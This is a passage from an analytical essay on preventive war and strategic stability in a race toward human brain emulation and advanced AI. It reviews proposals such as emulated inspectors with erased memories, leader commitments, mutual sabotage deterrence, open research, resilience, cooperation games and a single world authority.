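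The two-period condition also implies that the state already ahead is more likely to attack, because the stronger a state is, the less its rival can offer it to stay at peace. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning now and a 50 per cent chance once its rival catches up loses 0.4 by waiting. Its rival can offer it only 0.1 more than it expects to gain by fighting now, so the leader attacks. A follower with an even chance today would not attack even if its chance later fell to zero.

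The main historical case counts against this prediction. The United States could see that its nuclear monopoly would end, yet it didn't attack the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at the time, and a war would still have brought heavy losses. A state leading in emulation that could disarm its rival would lose less by attacking and might have less time to act.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) puts much more weight on the danger to the leader from its rivals. It argues against the claim that the United States must race to build superintelligent AI because the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true and other governments know it, the paper says, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might then use hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against its data centres and chip factories, hoping that the war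 would stay limited. They would have to attack before the system worked.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. Rivals might not understand what was coming, the project might stay secret, or rivals might think they could still win the race. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely for a project of that size. For emulation, the last exception implies that a close race is less likely to provoke an attack on the leader than a lopsided one. A follower four years behind has less to lose by attacking than one three months behind, which can keep trying to win.

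The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage to examine its consequences, without arguing that it is real. Burdette and Demelash estimate the overall risk of war, accounting for the chance that leaders won't believe in such an advantage. They too find preventive attack most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first.

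Whether states fight therefore depends a lot on what their governments believe. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the same obstacles that make decisive victory hard for great powers today, and that preventive war should be unlikely if policymakers agree. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to an AGI. Participants who thought that the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. These recommendations are weak evidence of what a president would order, but they fit the idea that belief in a first-mover advantage is dangerous in itself.

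Import AI points out that telling leaders how powerful AI might become helps them to prepare, but could also persuade them that an attack is worth the risk. The same would be true of emulation. Openness reduces the danger that both sides expect to win, but it can increase the danger of preventive war by showing a state that is behind how much relative power it is about to lose.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Burdette and Demelash that war is unlikely, though they give several reasons to doubt it would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving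 explosively. Rendall and colleagues also note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could push the existing dispute over the island into war without anyone deciding to launch a preventive attack.

### How emulation would differ

Nuclear weapons and the importance of chips would restrain or tempt governments in a race for emulation much as they would in a race for AI. But emulation would be easier to believe in. A minister who finds superintelligence too abstract to fear could easily understand ten thousand copies of a rival's best missile designer. The moment of success would also be more obvious than in AI, because a scanned person would wake up in a computer and remember their own life. If a frightened government found out, it would have a clearer occasion to act. It might also act on a false report like the one about the fly.

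An attack might also work better against emulations than against AI, at least at first. If each mind needs thousands of chips, the leader can run emulations only in a few enormous data centres, which are easy to find. The saved copies, stored in mines, would survive the destruction of these centres, so the follower would gain only the time the leader needed to rebuild. The largest data centres now take just under two years to build. That is long enough for a follower six months behind to overtake the leader, but a follower four years behind would at most halve the gap, and would give a nuclear power a strong reason to retaliate.

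The leader's response to a strike could depend on whether it sees emulations as equipment or as citizens. If the follower destroyed a building that housed ten thousand emulations and no biological humans, a government that saw them as equipment might treat the strike as sabotage. But if it saw them as citizens, it would have lost ten thousand people, and the follower could hardly count on a limited war even if the leader could restart them all.

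Finally, emulation would shift power less if AI had already done most of what emulations can do. A follower whose chance of winning had fallen from 60 to 30 per cent because of AI might lose only another five percentage points because of emulation. In the two-period case, with d₁ at 0.3 and d₂ at 0.25, the leader can offer fourteen times what the follower loses by waiting. Any preventive war that AI causes will probably start before anyone has an emulation.

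## What could keep the peace

When power is shifting, governments may fight because they misjudge each other's strength or because they can't trust each other's promises. Most proposals for preventing such a war tackle one of these problems. Shulman wrote about emulations, as did Eckersley and Sandberg. The other proposals are about AI, and emulation would make some of them easier to carry out and others harder.

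### Inspectors who forget

Two states could agree to limit how many emulations they run, or to stop looking for each other's submarines. Each would want proof that the other was complying. But an inspector who can search a weapons laboratory thoroughly can also steal its secrets. Shulman suggests sending emulated inspectors and then erasing what they learned.

He imagines two states whose governments consist of copies of people they trust. The inspections would work like this:

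1. Each state picks a saved copy to act as its inspector. It tests the copy's loyalty beforehand with staged situations and by examining its software directly.
2. Copies from both states form a team. They run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code anyone can read.
3. The team watches the other country's sites, and every member sees the same sensor feeds.
4. Any member can raise the alarm independently. All messages are public and very short, so that nobody can hide a code in them.
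5. The inspectors regularly go back to their saved states and lose all memory of what they saw.

If this worked, a navy could let its rival's most loyal officers into a submarine base without fear that they would reveal where the submarines were. Both states would know much more about each other's strength. They could also trust each other's promises more, because each could detect early on if the other was cheating.

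The messages would have to be very short, because seven letters are enough to give a submarine's position anywhere in the world's oceans to the nearest square kilometre. A safer rule would allow only "compliant" or "violation", sent once a week at a fixed time. An inspector would then need 29 weeks to send the same position in code, and many of the messages would be false alarms.

But a one-word verdict proves very little. If the follower's inspector reports a violation and the leader's inspector denies it, the rest of the world learns only that they disagree. The states could agree that any alarm opens the site to a wider search, but then a state could raise a false alarm in order to spy.

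Resetting the inspectors also makes them worse at their job. An inspector who starts afresh every morning can't notice that the same lorry arrives every Tuesday. Inspectors could leave notes for their successors inside the sealed computer, but it would then contain the secrets the resets were meant to protect.

Verifying the hardware may be the hardest part. Anyone can read an open-source program, but that doesn't prove that a particular chip is running it. A host who controlled the chips might feed the inspectors false information, or copy and interrogate them unless encryption of the kind Christiano describes prevented it. A cautious government would therefore send inspectors who knew no valuable secrets.

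With today's chips, the memory needed to run a single emulated inspector would fill a large data centre, so the team couldn't travel. It would have to run in a neutral country and watch through cables, which would give the inspected country another chance to fake what the team saw.

Shulman's method also requires both states to have emulations, so it can't reassure a follower during the months or years when only the leader has them. Preventive war is most likely in that period. AI might provide the reassurance instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that an AI system could examine the code and commands at a rival's data centre and report only whether the site was breaking the rules. They call the idea speculative.

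Both governments would have to be sure that the AI contained no hidden instructions. A government might prefer a copy of an officer it knew, although *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI. AI still looks more useful for this job, because it needs far fewer chips and states could have it in place before the first emulation is running.

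### Promises from the leader

Inspectors could tell the follower what the leader has, but not what the leader will do once nobody can stop it. Patell and Guest look for ways in which the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. A follower that believed such a promise would have much less reason to start a preventive war.

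The leader's promise not to attack is hard to believe partly because of the power-shift problem. A penalty that would restrain the leader today may be too small to restrain it later. Suppose the leader deposits a tenth of its yearly output with a neutral country and loses the deposit if it attacks anyone. A year later, the deposit is worth a twentieth of its yearly output if its economy doubles every year, but only about one part in 40,000 if its economy doubles every month.

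Another problem is that intentions change. The next president may be more aggressive than the current one, who may also become more aggressive when conquest looks easy.

The paper's appendix models the argument as a game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal and loses m by doing so. The follower sees the signal and then either attacks, in which case each side loses c, or waits, in which case the leader becomes overwhelmingly powerful and can conquer it. An aggressive leader gains V_D from conquest, while a restrained one gains nothing. A conquered follower loses V_B, which is more than c.

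Suppose V_D is 100 and c is 20, and the leader tries to prove its good intentions by spending a lot of money. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also get its chance at conquest. Any amount too high for the aggressive leader would also be too high for the restrained one, so the follower can't tell from the spending which kind of leader it faces. Spreading the payments over many years doesn't help.

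It works better to have a penalty that the leader pays only if it attacks. Even an aggressive leader will then keep the peace if

**m ≥ V_D**

so the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from conquest. The follower doesn't need to know what kind of leader it faces. But Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would be a large enough penalty. Voters might forgive a broken promise to an enemy, and other countries would find it hard to punish a state that had just become overwhelmingly powerful.

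Even a large enough penalty can fail if the leader's intentions might change. If p is the chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive, the follower will wait only if

**p ≤ c / V_B**

If the cost of war, c, is 20 and V_B is 100, the follower will accept at most a 20 per cent risk of conquest. If robots and saved copies cut c to 5, it will accept at most 5 per cent. A lower cost of war therefore makes the follower harder to reassure, as well as making attack more tempting.

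The same inequality also gives some grounds for hope, because a real follower would be unsure about much more than the leader's intentions. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that overwhelming power is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the leader would then get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the leader would then use it for conquest. The overall risk of conquest is 22 per cent, and the follower attacks. If the leader's promises lower only the last figure, to 50 per cent, the overall risk falls to 18 per cent and the follower waits. Patell and Guest think restraint is most useful in uncertain cases like this.

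Modest steps proposed for the United States include appointing commanders with a record of restraint and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so an attack by machines that ended within an hour might fall outside it on both counts.

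A leader could also keep many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy them. A leader that lost half its chips this way would need one doubling of its computing power to recover, which would take a year if computing power doubled yearly but only a month if it doubled monthly. The leader might try to take the chips back by force, but then it would have to attack two countries at once. If emulations ran on the chips, the leader would also have to trust the host not to copy its best engineers.

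More ambitious measures would try to make conquest impossible. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, or that disable themselves when they cross a border. A related idea is a switch that cuts the power to the leader's military data centres if sensors detect that the leader has struck first. Both depend on sensors that neither side can fool, and a false alarm could leave the leader defenceless. The follower would also need to know that the leader had no other weapons. Ten thousand emulated engineers could probably design new ones, so the restrictions would also have to cover the engineers.

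Emulation might help with the problem of changing intentions. If emulated officers controlled the leader's weapons, and the leader regularly restarted them from the same saved copy, their attitudes would hardly change. The follower could test that copy for itself, but it would still have to be sure that nobody else could fire the weapons or replace the officers. The leader would also be letting an enemy study the minds in charge of its defences.

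### Threats of sabotage

If promises aren't enough, the follower can try to stop the leader from getting so far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers will sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligent AI if it looks dangerous, and that because each expects this, none will openly seek dominance. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The standoff would prevent war by preventing the large shift in power that gives states a reason to fight.

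Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt its rival's software or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling and power systems of data centres, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other.

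IAPS divides the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the follower:

| Premise | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Its nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | It may fear retaliation, or hope to catch up instead |
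| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its projects underground |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The last premise is more plausible if China also offers to limit its own AI, because the United States could then present its retreat as a fair bargain.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. If success is worth 100 and the project costs 5, the state will go ahead unless it expects sabotage to succeed at least 95 per cent of the time.

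Sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can return to the last version that worked. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI, but this only slows them down. A follower that wanted to do more than cause delays would have to threaten much wider attacks, which would make a major war more likely.

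In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards, because the nuclear peace rested on the threat of retaliation, while a standoff based on sabotage would require both sides to be always ready to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the danger comes from the race itself. States would be tempted to attack with or without an agreed set of steps, and the steps would at least give them other measures to try before starting a war. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja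 want to gain some years for governments to set up proper inspections.

This is a good argument for telling a rival what would alarm you, but a weaker one for keeping data centres exposed, because, as critics point out, exposed data centres would reward whoever struck first. Delaying the leader has some value. If strength doubles every year, a six-month delay cuts a one-year lead from twice the follower's strength to 1.4 times. But a follower that wants only a delay can rely on spying and secret sabotage, so it has little reason to risk firing missiles.

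The best time to sabotage an emulation project would be before it had scanned a brain, because once the leader had hidden copies of the scan, the follower could destroy only the computers. MIRI wants governments to set limits at an early, visible stage of AI development, such as making advanced chips or building very large data centres. For emulation, the equivalent might be building a plant with thousands of microscopes, which would be hard to hide and of no use to an AI company. But researchers who want to cure brain diseases might build the same kind of plant, so an attack could easily hit the wrong project.

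### Open research

A country that is behind in developing emulation has less reason to sabotage the leader's project if it can use the results too. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation with open scientific methods and free, open-source software. If every country got the method at about the same time, the leader's head start would almost disappear. Governments could also judge each other's strength better, because they would all know how much computing power an emulated mind needs.

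Even if the software were open, some states could have more chips than others. But a state could see a rival's larger stock years in advance and would have time to adjust, so this inequality should be less dangerous than a secret breakthrough.

The recommendation works only if owners can keep control of their computers. If they can't, states might fear one another less, but they would have to worry about anyone who could steal enough computing power to run emulations.

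Openness may also fail when it matters. A state could use everyone else's published work for twenty years, find the last missing rule for how neurons behave, and keep it secret. Physicists in the United States and Britain stopped publishing their work on nuclear fission early in the Second World War. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A sudden stop in neuroscience publications would be a similar warning, but other states would learn from it only that they were behind.

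States could reduce this risk by working together on the final stages of development. Hendrycks and colleagues mention proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and compare them to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A joint emulation project would be easier to agree on now, while no state has anything to give up. Its members would still need to check that none of them was running a secret project.

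### Preparing to come second

Mazarr's alternative to sabotage, "Resilient Equilibrium", is to make falling behind in AI less frightening. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI and would watch each other closely. They would also keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their societies to withstand attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to knock out and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. RAND argued in July 2026 that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that lost the initial race to advanced AI pull ahead later.

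A follower facing emulations could make its nuclear forces resilient in the same way, by keeping its submarines, decoys and command links ahead of the leader's engineers. It would then lose much less by falling behind, and it wouldn't have to trust anyone or wait for a treaty. Resilience is therefore the most practical remedy, despite the expense.

A government can't fully combine resilience with mutual sabotage. Resilience means hiding, dispersing and protecting data centres, while mutual sabotage requires them to stay exposed. If one side prepares to survive attacks while the other relies on being able to carry them out, the second side may strike while it still can.

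What a state protects also matters. Hidden submarines make a country dangerous to attack but don't make it safer for that country to start a war. Saved copies of its leaders and engineers deter attack and also make starting a war safer. A trailing state that stored copies of its whole government in a mine might call this a precaution, but the leading state could reasonably wonder whether it was preparing to attack.

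Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly becomes defenceless. He accepts that a single clear threshold could change this. Emulation might be such a threshold if neuroscience is the last obstacle and the necessary chips already exist. A country that was behind would then have to prepare years before it had any proof of danger.

### When cooperation beats racing

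*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple game to work out when two countries would agree to go slowly. Each country chooses to be cautious or to race. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Racing by either country also creates dangers, such as losing control of the technology or starting a war, that lower both countries' payoffs by c.

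Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does if

**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

The left side is what a country gains on average by racing against a cautious rival. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 per cent, so the left side is 24. The table shows what a country can expect when the danger is small and when it is large.

| What happens | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
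| It races and its rival is cautious | 74 | 44 |
| It is cautious and its rival races | 26 | −4 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 |

When c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, so they end up with 50 each instead of 60. When c is 40, neither wants to race as long as the other stays cautious. But each would race if it expected the other to, so they still need a way to check on each other.

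A government might see less danger in emulations than in superintelligent AI, because emulations are copies of people. This would make cooperation harder, since a smaller c makes racing more attractive. Sharing the benefits would make cooperation easier. If the winner guaranteed the loser 75 instead of 20, a country would gain only 7.5 on average by racing, and caution would be stable even with c at 10. But the loser would again have to trust a promise from a country that had just become much stronger.

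Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. Let p be the chance that nobody succeeds in a given round. C is what each country earns in a round without success if both are cautious, and F is what one earns by racing alone. If each country has to choose one policy and stick to it, caution is stable when

**((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F**

If c is 10, the second bracket is 14. When the chance of success is 5 per cent a year, caution has to be worth only 0.7 a year more than racing. When the chance is 50 per cent, it has to be worth 14 more. Agreements are therefore easiest to keep while success is a long way off, as it seems to be for human emulation. Caution might even be worth more than racing in the meantime, because scientists who share brain data can use it for medicine.

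Each country can also threaten to race forever if the other starts racing. When success is unlikely in any one year, this threat keeps both cautious as long as a year of mutual caution is better for both than a year of mutual racing. The threat works only if each can detect whether the other is racing, so it too depends on inspection.

The model assumes that both countries are equally strong and see the same risks. Neither country can attack in the model, so one that falls behind can't start a preventive war. The model is more useful for showing what makes an agreement stable than for predicting whether a frightened government would keep one.

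### A single world authority

An agreement between states is not fully secure unless someone can enforce it. Shulman suggests that joint inspection teams could grow until they formed a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single authority that governs the whole world. This authority could punish any state that broke an agreement, so leader and follower would no longer need to trust each other or fear what the other might become.

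Emulation would make such an authority easier to create. The authority could staff its army, civil service and police with copies of a few saved minds, and replace each copy after a short period of work so that its loyalties never changed. Shulman imagines that there could be as many officials as other residents. He thinks emulations might want such a government to protect them from one another. Without it, competition could force them to accept risky changes to their own minds, until the population had lost most of what people value.

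Watching everyone this way would be impossible at first. Each emulation would use 700 kilowatts, so running one for each of the world's eight billion people would take about 1,600 times as much electricity as the world generates today. But AI could do most of the watching with far less electricity, and the authority might need only a few thousand emulations in the most important posts.

Shulman recognises that the same officials could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides, the officials stopped believing in the regime or a foreign power won a war. An emulated ruler wouldn't age, soldiers restarted every week from a loyal copy wouldn't change sides, and no foreign powers would be left. Even a good government might enforce the opinions of its founders for thousands of years.

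The authority could staff every important office with copies from many countries and give each the power to raise a public alarm, as in Shulman's inspection teams. It could also limit itself to a few tasks, such as preventing attacks between states. These safeguards would work only while the groups stayed independent. If one group secretly gained control of the saved copies, it could replace all the others.

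States would also have to agree on who should run the authority while they still distrusted one another. If the leader could impose it alone, the follower would face a permanent loss of power, which would give it a very strong reason to start a preventive war. A world authority is therefore much safer if states create it while they are still roughly equal, but at that stage the strongest may hope to do better by winning the race.
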